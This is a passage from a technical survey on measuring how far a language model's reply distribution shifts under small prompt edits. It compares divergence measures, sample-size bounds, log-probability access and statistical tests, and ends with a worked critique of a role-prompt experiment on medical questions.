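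The tokens in a real reply depend on each other. Most are nearly certain given the earlier ones, and if the typo affects only the model's first decision, the rest of the reply adds nothing to the divergence. *VeriCache* (2026), on shortcuts in the memory a model keeps while writing, states that the KL divergence grows steadily, to at least εT over T tokens, if the average divergence per token never drops below some floor ε.

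That kind of growth appears in practice, even when the prompt is unchanged. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models*, ran the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, and estimated the distance between the distributions of replies. The total variation grew with length and reached 0.586 at 500 tokens. The distance also differed between prompts by about as much as its own size. About half of the distance at 500 tokens came from replies containing a token that one program allowed and the other had cut from its list of the 20 most likely, so a KL estimate would have been infinite. When they rescored the same texts in batches of 256 or 1,024 instead of the original 512, the estimate fell to 0.363 and 0.423 respectively. This model would therefore fail a threshold of 0.1 on 500-token replies just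 because the software changed. Price and colleagues advise testers to state the length, sampling settings and serving conditions alongside any such distance.

Some of the length penalty is fair. If every line of a reply can contain a wrong dose, a long reply gives the typo more chances to cause one, and a patient would want the test to count them all. A threshold that rises with length, such as 0.01 nats per token, would remove the penalty. But at 500 tokens it permits 5 nats, which limits the total variation only to 0.997, barely below its maximum of 1.

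### Maloyan's per-token score

The measure in Maloyan's thesis, called R_stab, stays at the token level throughout. The calculation starts from a reference reply y* to the original prompt, which is normally the text the model writes under greedy decoding. The tester feeds this text to the model twice, after the original prompt and after an edited one, and at every position compares the two next-token distributions. (Feeding a model a fixed text instead of its own output is known as teacher forcing.) Averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence over the T tokens of the reference gives

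D_T(x, x') = (1/T) Σ_t JS( p(· | x, y*_<t), p(· | x', y*_<t) ).

The score is then

R_stab = average over prompts x of [ 1 − max over x' in B(x) of D_T(x, x') / C ],

where C is the largest value the divergence can take. Maloyan uses logarithms to base 2, which makes C equal to 1. A score of 1 means that no permitted edit changes any next-token distribution along the reference.

Averaging over positions removes the length penalty. In the two-way example, the divergence is about 0.0036 at every token, so the score is 0.996 at any length, even at 2,000 tokens, where the total variation exceeds 0.99. But the average also hides a change to a single decisive token. Suppose a 500-token reply states its recommendation once, as a letter, and an edit changes that letter with certainty from A to C while leaving every other next-token distribution along the reference unchanged. The divergence is 1 at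 that position and 0 at the other 499, so the average is 0.002 and the score is 0.998, which is better than the 0.996 for the harmless drift.

Because the score depends on the choice of reference reply, a comparison between models needs one fixed procedure for choosing it. Swapping the original and edited prompts also changes the reference reply and hence the score, even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric. Maloyan made the score one-directional to measure the departure from the model's behaviour on the original prompt, and suggests averaging the two directions when a tester needs a symmetric figure.

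### Why the score doesn't limit harmful replies

A cruder measure in the same thesis, R_class, does limit the rate of undesirable outputs. It treats the model as deterministic, for example under greedy decoding, and is the share of prompts x on which no edit in B(x) changes the output. If the model never gives an undesirable output on unedited prompts, an attacker restricted to these edits can cause one only by changing the output, so the rate of undesirable outputs under attack is at most 1 − R_class. If the model already gives undesirable outputs on a share β of unedited prompts, the limit is β + 1 − R_class.

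Maloyan states that R_stab has no direct counterpart to this bound and leaves a rigorous one as an open problem. Pinsker's inequality doesn't give one, because it needs the divergence between distributions of whole replies, whereas D_T averages over the positions of a single text.

R_stab can miss harmful changes when the model samples its replies. Suppose the reference reply begins with A, and an edit to the prompt changes nothing along that reply, so R_stab is a perfect 1. The model begins with B 20% of the time, and after B the original prompt leads to sound advice while the edited one leads to a recommendation to take ten tablets. The edit has raised the probability of a harmful reply from 0 to 0.2. The chain rule would register this because it averages over all the prefixes the model might write. A long greedy reply almost never comes up in sampling, so nearly all the replies users receive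 differ from the one the tester measured. The probability of harm could therefore rise almost to 1 without lowering R_stab, and no function of R_stab alone can rule that out.

Maloyan also compared the two scores on a real model, GPT-4o-mini, using 20 prompts and five small edits to each, such as an inserted word or changed punctuation. R_stab averaged 0.115 and ranged from 0.005 to 0.540 across prompts, while 5% of the edits left the reply unchanged. Maloyan considers the result consistent with the hypothesis that R_stab is never lower than R_class in practice, but not statistical confirmation of it.

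The experiment is weak evidence about R_stab as defined, because the model was available only through an online interface, without teacher forcing. Each prompt therefore produced its own reply, and the calculation compared the two replies position by position. Once the replies differ, it compares the next word of one sentence with the next word of another, and the divergence is large whether or not the edit still matters. The figure of 0.115 probably reflects how early the replies began to differ. The interface also returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, which raises the score, but this error may be small. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the first token of replies under prompts with and without details of the user's identity. In the strongly diverging cases that the researchers inspected, 20 tokens accounted for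 over 90% of the divergence.

### Grouping replies that mean the same

Suppose that every choice in the two-way example is between synonyms, such as "begin" and "start". The typo then shifts the distribution of whole replies by 0.88 in total variation, but no reader is worse off. This is the paraphrase objection to any measure on strings. A sampler can say the same thing in very many ways, and a string-based distance counts every shift in probability among them.

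One option is to group replies by meaning before measuring the shift. The best-known procedure comes from *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which measures a model's uncertainty about a single prompt. The procedure samples replies, groups those with the same meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group, and calculates the entropy over the groups. A second model usually decides whether two replies mean the same by checking whether each entails the other.

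Comparing two prompts requires the same classes for both. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) compares answers across several models and several readings of an ambiguous question. It pools all the answers, groups them once, and then adds up the probability of each class under each distribution. A robustness test could do the same with the replies to x and x', then take the total variation between the two sets of class probabilities. If the interface doesn't reveal probabilities, the tester can use the share of sampled replies in each class instead. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) describes this substitution for the entropy calculation.

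If replies are grouped perfectly by meaning, paraphrasing does not add to the measured shift. The length penalty also mostly disappears, since a triage reply of 500 tokens may still have only three possible recommendations. Because the grouping is a function of the reply, the distance between distributions over meanings is never larger than the distance between distributions over replies, by the data-processing inequality. A generator that meets a limit on the shift in whole replies therefore meets the same limit on the shift in meanings.

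In exchange, the bound covers only what the grouping separates. Let S be the set of harmful replies, and let C be all the classes that contain at least one of them. A total variation bound of r on the classes gives

P_x'(S) ≤ P_x(C) + r.

If the harmful replies fill whole classes, C is the same as S and the guarantee is as strong as before. But suppose the grouping model puts "take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" in one class, which has probability 0.6 on the original prompt. With r = 0.01, the probability of "take ten tablets" may then rise from zero to 0.61.

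| Edit | Total variation, whole replies | Average Jensen–Shannon divergence per token (0 to 1) | Total variation, meanings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of one synonym over another move from 50/50 to 57/43 at every token | 0.88 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| Recommendation changes from A to C, all else equal | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| "One tablet" becomes "ten tablets", and the grouping model misses it | 1 | 0.002 | 0 |

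Such mistakes can come from practical limits as well as from bad judgement. In some runs, *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* gives the entailment model at most 100 tokens for each pair of answers and cuts the longer one first. This does little harm to short factual answers, but it would make two long replies look identical if they differed only in a warning near the end.

Sorting texts into separate classes also assumes that "means the same as" is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, a condition given in *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025). Transitivity means that if the first reply matches the second and the second matches the third, the first must match the third. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a language model to judge similarity. Because those judgements may not be transitive, it puts any two replies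 in the same class if a chain of matches connects them.

The choice of grouping rule can change the result completely. Take the replies "rest today", "rest for a day or two" and "rest for two days", and suppose the judge matches the middle one with each of the others but doesn't match those two with each other. The chain rule for matches puts all three in one class. The rule in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* compares each new reply with one representative of each class, so the classes depend on which reply comes first. If "rest today" comes first, "rest for two days" gets its own class. If the middle reply comes first, all three share one class. An edit that moves all the probability from "rest for a day or two" to "rest for two days" scores 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

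A claim about every member of B(x) also requires the classes to be fixed in advance. If a tester regroups the replies for each edited prompt, the classes differ from one edit to the next, and a single r no longer applies to one list of meanings. For triage, a clinician could define the classes as the three recommendations plus a class for any reply that gives a wrong dose. The bound would then cover exactly those outcomes. It would not cover a reply that insulted the patient or revealed someone else's records unless the clinician had included a class for such replies.

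### Distances between embeddings

When replies are sorted into groups, a small difference in wording counts in full if it puts two replies in different groups and not at all otherwise. A Wasserstein distance can instead count small differences less than large ones. An embedding model turns each reply into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together, and the distance between vectors serves as the ground distance. For example, an embedding might put "See a doctor today" at distance 0.1 from "You should see a doctor today" and at distance 0.9 from "Stay at home". If an edit then moves 0.1 of probability away from the first reply, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 when that probability goes to the second reply and 0.09 when it goes to "Stay at home".

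Those numbers depend on the embedding as well as the generator. Another embedding model might put "Stay at home" at a distance of 0.3, since both replies are short pieces of medical advice, and the same shift would then measure 0.03. With r = 0.05, the generator would pass under this embedding and fail under the first. Even multiplying every vector by ten would multiply the distance by ten. A threshold therefore has no meaning without the name and version of the embedding model.

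As with a distance that counts words, a bound on the distance between embeddings is a weak guarantee wherever harmful replies lie close to harmless ones. Embedding models learn similarity from ordinary text, and this training doesn't ensure that they place "one tablet" far from "ten tablets".

Representing a long reply with one vector also loses detail. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps an embedding for every token, treats each reply as a cloud of points and measures the Wasserstein distance between clouds. It uses these distances to find how widely the replies to a single prompt scatter. A robustness test could use the same measure as its ground distance between replies, though the tester would also have to choose which layer of the network supplies the embeddings. If all tokens have equal weight, changing one word in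 a 500-token reply directly moves only one five-hundredth of the cloud, which is much the same dilution as in Maloyan's average.

*Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025), on predicting votes with simulated voters, measures shift in the model's internal representations rather than in finished replies. Its proxy for prompt sensitivity is the Wasserstein distance between the distribution for one wording of a prompt and a barycentre (an average distribution). A large shift in the representations may leave the replies unchanged, and guaranteeing that a small one has only a limited effect on the replies would require a Lipschitz constant for the layers in between.

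### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models start from masked or noisy tokens and revise them over several rounds. P_x is still a distribution over finished replies, so comparisons of whole replies and of meanings carry over unchanged. Token-level comparisons no longer work as they are, because the model has no prefix at any step. A tester who wanted an equivalent of Maloyan's reference reply would have to fix a whole sequence of half-finished drafts.

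The KL chain rule can be applied to rounds instead of positions. If each round depends only on the prompt and the current draft, the drafts form a Markov chain. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* gives the divergence between two such chains as the sum of the expected divergences of their steps. Users receive only the last draft, and by the data-processing inequality, discarding the earlier ones can't increase the divergence. The sum over rounds is therefore an upper bound on the divergence between replies. For a left-to-right model the two are equal, because the finished text contains every earlier draft.

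Work on this is at an early stage. Vidyashankar, in *Divergence-Based methods for Diffusion LLMs*, proposes tracking KL, total variation and related divergences both across the denoising steps and between the resulting distributions of text. Measurements so far suggest that the order in which a model writes text doesn't determine how robust it is. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, compared two size-matched pairs of diffusion and left-to-right models under 32 kinds of natural change to the prompt. They found that robustness to everyday noise depended on the particular trained weights rather than on the architecture.

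## How many samples does it take to estimate the shift between two prompts?

Suppose a tester wants to estimate the total variation distance between a model's output distributions for a prompt and an edited version of it, to within 0.05. The number of replies needed depends on how many different replies the model could give and what the tester can see about each one. If the model picks one of three letters, about 2,000 replies to each prompt are enough. If it writes 20 tokens of free text, the same method could take more than 10^80 replies. But if the tester can also read the probability that the model gives to any chosen reply (log-probability access), 738 replies are enough at any length.

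### Three letters

The simplest case is a single event, such as answer A, "see a doctor today". The tester draws N replies to each prompt and subtracts one share of A answers from the other. By Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of independent, bounded draws, the observed difference is off from the true one by h or more with probability at most 2e^(−Nh²). For h = 0.05, this bound falls to 5% at N = 1,476 replies per prompt.

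To estimate the total variation over three letters, the tester only needs to check A, B and C, because the probability of "B or C" changes by exactly as much as that of A, in the opposite direction. To estimate all three differences to within 0.05 of their true values at once, with 95% confidence, the tester needs N = 1,915. The plug-in estimate, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed shares, is then also within 0.05 of the total variation. Ten letters give 511 events to check and require an N of about 3,970. Each further letter roughly doubles the number of events and adds about 277 to N, so N grows roughly linearly with the number of possible replies.

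### Free text, seen only as samples

A reply of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible values. The plug-in estimate fails here because it is 1 whenever no text occurs twice, even if the tester compares the prompt with itself. Nicholson's runs at temperature 0.7 already had this problem, since nearly every reply was a new text.

The plug-in estimate is too high because of the absolute values. Sampling noise makes the observed shares of a reply differ even when its true probability is the same on both prompts, and taking absolute values makes these differences add up instead of cancelling. With S equally likely replies, each share is off by about 1/√(SN), and S such errors add up to √(S/N). *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* (Jiao, Han and Weissman, 2017) confirms that the plug-in estimate's worst-case squared error is of order S/N for the sum of absolute differences,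 which is twice the total variation. It also proves that the best possible method has a worst-case squared error of order S/(N ln N), which is only a logarithmic improvement. The paper's estimator reaches this rate by replacing |p − q| near p = q, where the function has a sharp corner, with a polynomial that the tester can estimate without bias. In the worst case, every method still needs far more than S/ln S samples, and S/ln S is about 5 × 10^91 for 20 tokens.

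No method can avoid this kind of limit. Suppose the original prompt gives equal probability to a random half of the 10^94 texts, and the edited prompt does the same with either that half or the other half. The total variation is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, but in both cases the tester sees a list of texts without repeats. Only a text that occurred under both prompts would tell the two cases apart, and finding one would take about 10^47 draws.

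Real replies are much less spread out. If each of the 20 tokens has one nat of entropy, most of the probability falls on about e^20, or 500 million, texts. S/ln S is then about 24 million, which is a large but conceivable number of samples. At 500 tokens, however, the number of texts rises to e^500, or about 10^217.

A tester needs far fewer samples if the interface can continue a reply from any starting text. The probability of a reply is the product of its next-token probabilities, and at each position the sampler keeps at most k tokens, where k is often about 20. Price and colleagues draw a reply from one of the two prompts at random, then sample the next token many times at every position, after each prompt, to estimate the two probabilities P_x(y) and P_x'(y). The average of |P_x(y) − P_x'(y)| / (P_x(y) + P_x'(y)) over such replies is the total variation. The relative errors build up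 along the reply, so a longer reply needs more draws at each position, and it also has more positions. The total is about n²k/h² draws for a reply of n tokens, apart from constants and logarithms. To keep the number of draws that low, Price and colleagues combine many rough estimates with a few precise ones that correct them. They also prove that every method needs at least about nk/h² draws, and leave open whether the extra factor of n is necessary.

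*Distance Estimation for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (2023) assumes stronger access, where the tester can fix any positions in a string and sample the rest. With a model that generates text from left to right, the tester can fix only the beginning.

### KL divergence and Wasserstein distance from samples

A robustness claim needs an upper limit on the shift, and samples alone can't provide one for the KL divergence. Any original prompt's output distribution P_x can be changed slightly to include a one-in-a-billion chance of a reply that the edited prompt x' never produces. KL(P_x ‖ P_x') then becomes infinite, but a few thousand samples will almost certainly look the same as before. The total variation distance changes by at most a billionth.

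Samples can prove that a KL divergence is large, but only up to a point. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, showed that if a method gives valid lower bounds for all distributions, it can't reliably report a bound above ln N from N samples. Their proof lets the tester know one distribution, P, completely and draw N samples from the other, Q. Now replace Q with the mixture

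Q̃ = (1 − 1/N) · Q + (1/N) · P.

The mixture Q̃ = (1 − 1/N)Q + (1/N)P gives every reply at least 1/N of its probability under P, so the log-ratio of P to Q̃ never exceeds ln N, and neither does its average under P, KL(P ‖ Q̃). But with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least ¼ for N ≥ 2, all N samples from Q̃ come from its Q part and look exactly like samples from Q. A method that often reported more than ln N on samples from Q would therefore also do so too often on samples from Q̃, where the report would be false. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for methods that have only samples from both distributions.

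With 738 samples the ceiling is 6.6 nats, and with a million it is 13.8. Measuring the 20-nat shift that a typo caused over 2,000 tokens would take about 485 million samples. The ceiling doesn't matter to a tester who only wants to show that a shift exceeds 0.01 nats, but it does rule out measuring how far a long reply has diverged.

Estimating a Wasserstein distance can take many samples when the embedding space has many dimensions. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, show that the distance between a d-dimensional distribution and N samples from it shrinks only like N^(−1/d). Halving the error takes 1,024 times as many samples when d is 10, and about 10^30 times as many when d is 100. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) explains why. If we draw a ball of radius ρ around each sample, the N balls cover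 a volume of about Nρ^d. Unless ρ is at least about N^(−1/d), much of the probability lies outside the balls and has to travel at least ρ to reach a sample. Two batches of replies to the same prompt can therefore be far apart, so a tester has to measure that baseline before attributing a shift to a change in the prompt. The replies to one prompt may fill far fewer dimensions than the embedding has, which would reduce the number of samples needed, but the tester doesn't know how many dimensions they fill.

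### The same question with log-probability access

If the tester can read probabilities, there is no need to wait for a text to occur twice. Total variation is the probability that replies lose when the prompt changes, so it can be written as a sum over the losers only:

TV = Σ_y max(0, P_x(y) − P_x'(y)) = Σ_y P_x(y) · max(0, 1 − P_x'(y)/P_x(y)).

The last expression is an average over replies drawn from P_x. To estimate it, the tester draws many replies from the original prompt and, for each reply y, adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens after each of the two prompts. The tester then averages max(0, 1 − P_x'(y)/P_x(y)) over the replies. In the triage example, A scores 1 − 0.6/0.7 = 0.143, while B and C score 0 because the typo did not make them less likely. A comes up 70% of the time, so the average is 0.10, which is the correct shift.

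Every score lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of N scores is off by h or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nh²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

N = ln(2/0.05) / (2 · 0.05²) = 3.689 / 0.005 = 737.8,

so 738 replies are enough. The calculation involves neither the vocabulary nor the length of the reply. When the two distributions are identical, every score is exactly 0, so the upward bias of the plug-in estimate disappears as well.

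*Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* (Canonne and Rubinfeld, 2014) studies testers that can both draw samples and look up the probability of any item. It shows that such a tester can estimate the average of any bounded function of an item and its probability with few queries. Estimating the distance between two distributions over S items to within h takes about 1/h² queries, compared with about S/ln S with samples alone. The paper also proves that about 1/h² queries are necessary, because a method that used fewer could distinguish two slightly different coins with fewer tosses than that task requires.

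The table shows roughly how many samples it takes to estimate the shift with an error of 0.05, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first row counts whole replies, and the last three count single next-token queries. The formulas for those three rows come from Price and colleagues, with k = 20.

| What the tester can observe | 20-token replies | 500-token replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole replies only, worst case | more than 10^91 | more than 10^2345 |
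| Next tokens sampled after any chosen prefix | 3 million | 2 billion |
| Exact probabilities after any chosen prefix | 8,000 | 200,000 |
| The same probabilities with 10% random error | 10,000 | 1.2 million |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra samples than reducing the error. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence raises N only to 1,521. At 95% confidence, an error of 0.01 raises N to 18,445. A limit on very rare harmful replies would require an error of one in a million, which raises N to about 1.8 trillion.

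### Exact total variation is hard to compute

Calculating the total variation exactly is hard, even for a tester who can read every probability. *Total Variation Distance for Product Distributions is #P-Complete* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and Meel, 2024) shows that this is true even when all tokens are independent and each has only two options. Problems of this class involve counting the solutions to a puzzle, and researchers believe that no fast algorithm solves them. KL divergence is easy to calculate in the same setting because it adds up over tokens. In the earlier example with 57% and 43% at every token, we could compute the total variation by counting how often one option appeared, but only because all tokens had the same odds. Language models can produce distributions with independent tokens as a special case, so the difficulty applies to them too.

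This result doesn't conflict with the figure of 738, because it concerns exact values, while sampling gives an answer that is probably within 0.05 of the true value. Such an answer may still have a large relative error. If the true value were 10^(−30), the sampling estimate would be very close to it but wouldn't show that it differs from zero. *A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) gives a relative approximation for independent tokens, but *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2022) proves that finding one is NP-hard for sparse Bayesian networks, in which each variable depends on a few others.

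### Why the KL average can still be unstable

With log-probability access, KL(P_x ‖ P_x') can also be estimated by averaging ln(P_x(y)/P_x'(y)) over replies to the original prompt. But this log ratio has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply. Canonne and Rubinfeld had the same problem with entropy, and needed to ignore items below a cut-off probability to get a guarantee.

The earlier edit, which lowers the probability of one reply from 0.001 to e^(−1000), has a KL divergence of 0.99 nats, nearly all of it from that reply. In 48% of experiments with 738 replies, the estimate is about 0 because that reply never appears. The estimate is 1.35 if the reply appears once and 2.7 if it appears twice. These estimates are right on average, but none is close to 0.99. The same edit has a total variation of only 0.001.

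A tester who can read all the next-token probabilities can reduce the problem by using the chain rule to add up the exact next-token divergences along the sampled replies. Every sample then reveals the change if the affected reply differs from the others at the first token, but most samples still do not if the difference comes after a rare prefix. Adding small made-up counts avoids the infinite values that a sampler's cut-offs cause, but Price and colleagues note that the resulting estimate has no general guarantee and that the tester has to choose a setting.

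Unlimited ratios also cause trouble if the tester estimates the rate of harmful replies after the edit by reusing replies to the original prompt, weighting each by P_x'(y)/P_x(y). *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that this takes about e^KL samples, where KL is the divergence of the edited distribution from the original. That is 12 samples at 2.5 nats but 485 million at 20. Sampling replies to the edited prompt directly is safer.

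### Noisy probabilities

The estimate of 738 replies is based on exact probabilities. Random errors make the ratio P_x'(y)/P_x(y) differ from 1 even when the edit has no effect, and the formula counts only the ratios below 1, so the errors don't cancel. If each token probability has a random error of 1%, the log-ratio over 500 tokens is off by about 0.3, and two identical distributions appear about 0.1 apart.

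Price and colleagues measured such errors on five Qwen models with three software implementations of attention. Two were noisy only when a query shared a batch with others, the effect Thinking Machines had found. The remedy is to repeat each query and average the probabilities before calculating the ratio. When the researchers did this for two settings that turned out to use the same implementation, the estimated distance fell towards the value they got by comparing an implementation with itself. For two different implementations, it levelled off at a positive value. Averaging works only if the errors in repeated queries are independent, which a tester outside the company can't check.

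### What commercial interfaces reveal

Anyone who runs an open model can read the probability of every possible next token. Commercial services return much less. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists interfaces from OpenAI and Google that return the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) obtained probabilities for Gemini through Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, because the ordinary Gemini interface did not provide them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, in which 164 of the 710 that responded (23%) returned probabilities, covering 5, 8 or 20 tokens depending on the company.

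Even these services may not be enough. *Estimating the Effective Support Size in Constant Query Complexity* (2022) distinguishes an interface that reveals the probability of each item it samples from one that also reveals the probability of any item the tester chooses. The total variation estimate needs the second kind, because it uses the probability that the edited prompt would produce a reply sampled from the original prompt. In the example with the two halves of 10^94 texts, the first kind wouldn't help, since every sampled reply would have the same probability in both cases.

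An interface that continues a given text can substitute for the second kind. The tester supplies the reply one token at a time after the edited prompt and looks up each next token in the list of the 20 most likely. If the token isn't on the list, the tester learns only that it is less likely than the twentieth. To be sure not to underestimate the shift, the tester must then give the whole reply the maximum score of 1. If one token in 1,000 is missing from the list, 39% of 500-token replies contain a missing token, and the upper limit on the shift can rise by almost 0.39.

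### Kernel tests

Without probabilities, a tester can still compare some feature of the replies. Kernel tests choose a similarity score for pairs of replies and ask whether replies to the same prompt are more alike than replies to different prompts. The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is

MMD² = average similarity within P_x + average similarity within P_x' − 2 · average similarity between them.

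If similarity is 1 for identical replies and 0 otherwise, the triage typo gives 0.54 + 0.46 − 2 · 0.49 = 0.02. This equals the sum of the squared changes in probability, 0.1² + 0.1². *AgentProv* (2026) uses this score to check whether an online service is running the model it claims to, based on the model's choices among a few tools. With so few possible choices, enough samples will reveal any difference in their probabilities. For free text, exact matches are too rare for this score to work well.

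Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure similarity by counting the positions at which two replies have the same token. They used this score to compare services with the original models on the same prompts, but the test works equally well for two prompts and one model. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, they compare it with differences between samples drawn from the same distribution or shuffled together. In simulations with 25 prompts, 10 replies to each and a 5% false alarm rate, the median detection rate was 77.4% across changes such as lower numerical precision and watermarking, but it was much lower for the mildest reduction in precision. On commercial services in the summer of 2024, the test found that 11 of 31 differed from the weights Meta had released. Those tests pooled about 250 replies, so ten replies to a single pair of prompts would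 detect far less.

Two different distributions can have an MMD of zero under this score, because it depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. Suppose the replies give doses in tablets. The original prompt produces "adult two" and "child one" equally often, and the edited prompt produces "adult one" and "child two" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is 0, although the total variation is 1 and the child's dose has doubled. The score can also exaggerate a shift, because an extra "Well" at the start of a reply moves every later token to a new position.

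Later tests cost less or use more information. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that draws a single reply from the service and about 100 from a local copy of the model, then ranks the service's reply among them by its probability under the local copy. If the distributions match, all ranks are equally likely. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for inputs on which two tokens tie for first place and samples at low temperature, where a tiny change in the logits swaps the output. The method uses only the output tokens and costs about a thirtieth as much as existing ones. It is good at detecting that a model has changed, but it is a poor guide to the size of the shift on an ordinary prompt because it uses the inputs on which a tiny change has the largest effect.

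An MMD does not convert easily into total variation. Under the exact-match score, moving 0.1 of probability from reply A to reply B gives a squared MMD of 0.02, while the same total variation spread evenly over 1,000 replies gives 0.00004.

### No detected difference is not a small difference

Most of these tests start from the hypothesis that the two distributions are equal and reject it if the data make it implausible. If a test doesn't reject it, the shift may be small or the sample may be too small to detect it. With 50 replies to each triage prompt, a standard comparison of the shares of A would detect the fall from 0.7 to 0.6 only about 18% of the time. A tester who treated "no significant difference" as robustness would therefore usually pass this generator, and collecting fewer replies would make a pass more likely. With a million replies to each prompt, the same test would almost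 always detect a fall of 0.003, which may be too small to matter.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) addresses the second problem by setting a tolerance in advance and rejecting only if the shift exceeds it. The test repeatedly bets that the two models' outputs differ by more than the tolerance, and rejects when its winnings pass a threshold. A rejection is evidence of a breach, but the absence of one doesn't show that the shift is within the tolerance.

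To show that two distributions are close, the tester has to swap the usual hypotheses. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, start from the assumption that the distributions are at least θ apart and conclude that they are closer only if the data contradict it. Drug regulators have long faced the same problem when a cheaper medicine has to match an existing one. In the simplest version, the tester runs two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is below θ and the other that it is above −θ. For the share of A in triage, with θ = 0.05 and no true difference, about 1,440 replies to each prompt give an 80% chance of passing both tests.

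The total variation estimate can be used in an equivalence test. With 738 replies, the estimate falls more than 0.045 below the true value at most 5% of the time. To claim a shift below r = 0.10 with 95% confidence, the tester therefore needs an estimate of 0.055 or less. With r = 0.05, the estimate would have to be below 0.005, so a generator with a true shift of 0.02 would almost certainly fail until the tester collected more replies. This test puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the shift is small, and a small sample makes the test harder to pass.

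For MMD, Liu and Gandy offer two ways to set the cut-off. One treats the estimate as normally distributed, but it can declare equivalence too often when the margin θ is small. The other recomputes the statistic on randomly reweighted data, which controls that error better but more often fails to recognise distributions that are close. They also suggest choosing θ from the data, as the smallest margin that the test can confirm with a given probability. This would be a mistake for a robustness claim, because a tester who collected fewer replies would be allowed a larger shift.

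## How far do real models' replies shift when a prompt is slightly changed?

Researchers measure these shifts in real models by comparing either many sampled replies or the probabilities of a few possible answers. The most general method, distribution-based perturbation analysis (Rauba et al., ICML 2025), needs only sampled replies, so it works on any commercial chatbot.

### Similarities within and across two sets of replies

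The tester samples k replies to the original prompt and k to the edited one, and an embedding model turns each reply into a vector. The tester makes two lists of cosine similarities, which measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The first list covers every pair of replies to the original prompt, and the second covers every pair with one reply from each prompt. If the edit has no effect, the two lists should look alike apart from chance. The effect size, ω, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists, with each treated as a distribution.

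To check whether chance could explain ω, the tester pools all 2k replies, splits them at random into two sets of k, and recalculates ω. If c of B reshuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B). The method reshuffles replies rather than similarity scores because each reply contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent. Reshuffling requires no new replies, which are usually the main cost.

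ω measures a shift in similarities, which can be very different from the shift in replies. Suppose an embedding puts the three triage answers equally far apart, so that two replies either match or don't. On the original prompt 54% of pairs match, and across the original and misspelt prompts 49% do. With unlimited samples, ω is about 0.001 nats, although the total variation is 0.10. Another edit could remove answer B and raise C, "stay at home", from 0.1 to 0.267. Then 54% of pairs match across the prompts as well, and ω is exactly zero for a total variation of 0.2. The MMD would detect this edit because it also compares the replies to the edited prompt with one another.

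### Acting as a doctor or a comedian

In the main experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked nine models a healthcare question, then asked it again with an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front. They expected the four medical roles to leave the replies unchanged and four other roles to shift them. The table gives ω for four of the models, with † marking p-values below 0.05. (NeurIPS is a machine learning conference.)

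| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41† |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24† |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30† |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32† | 0.24 | 0.36† | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26† | 0.31† | 0.18 |
| NeurIPS reviewer | 0.28† | 0.28† | 0.30† | 0.19 |
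| Child | 0.27 | 0.33† | 0.19 | 0.14 |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 largely behaved as expected. None of the medical roles had a significant effect on either model, while five of the eight tests with other roles found one. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama-3.1-8B followed the expected pattern at least as well as GPT-4. Together, the other six small models had seven significant results for medical roles and only three for other roles. Two of them, Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt, had none. A model whose medical advice doesn't change when the user asks it to act as a comedian may be ignoring the instruction, or its replies may vary so much that the test can't detect the change, and neither would make it robust in any useful sense.

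The effect sizes (ω) for GPT-4's medical roles are far above zero even though the test found no significant shift. A result is not significant when at least 5% of random reshuffles equal or exceed it, so much of a value such as 0.20 may be sampling noise. The noise also differs between models. An ω of 0.27 was not significant for GPT-4 acting as a child, while 0.24 was significant for Gemma acting as a nurse. ω therefore can't be read as the permitted shift r, and comparing ω across models doesn't show which model shifted more.

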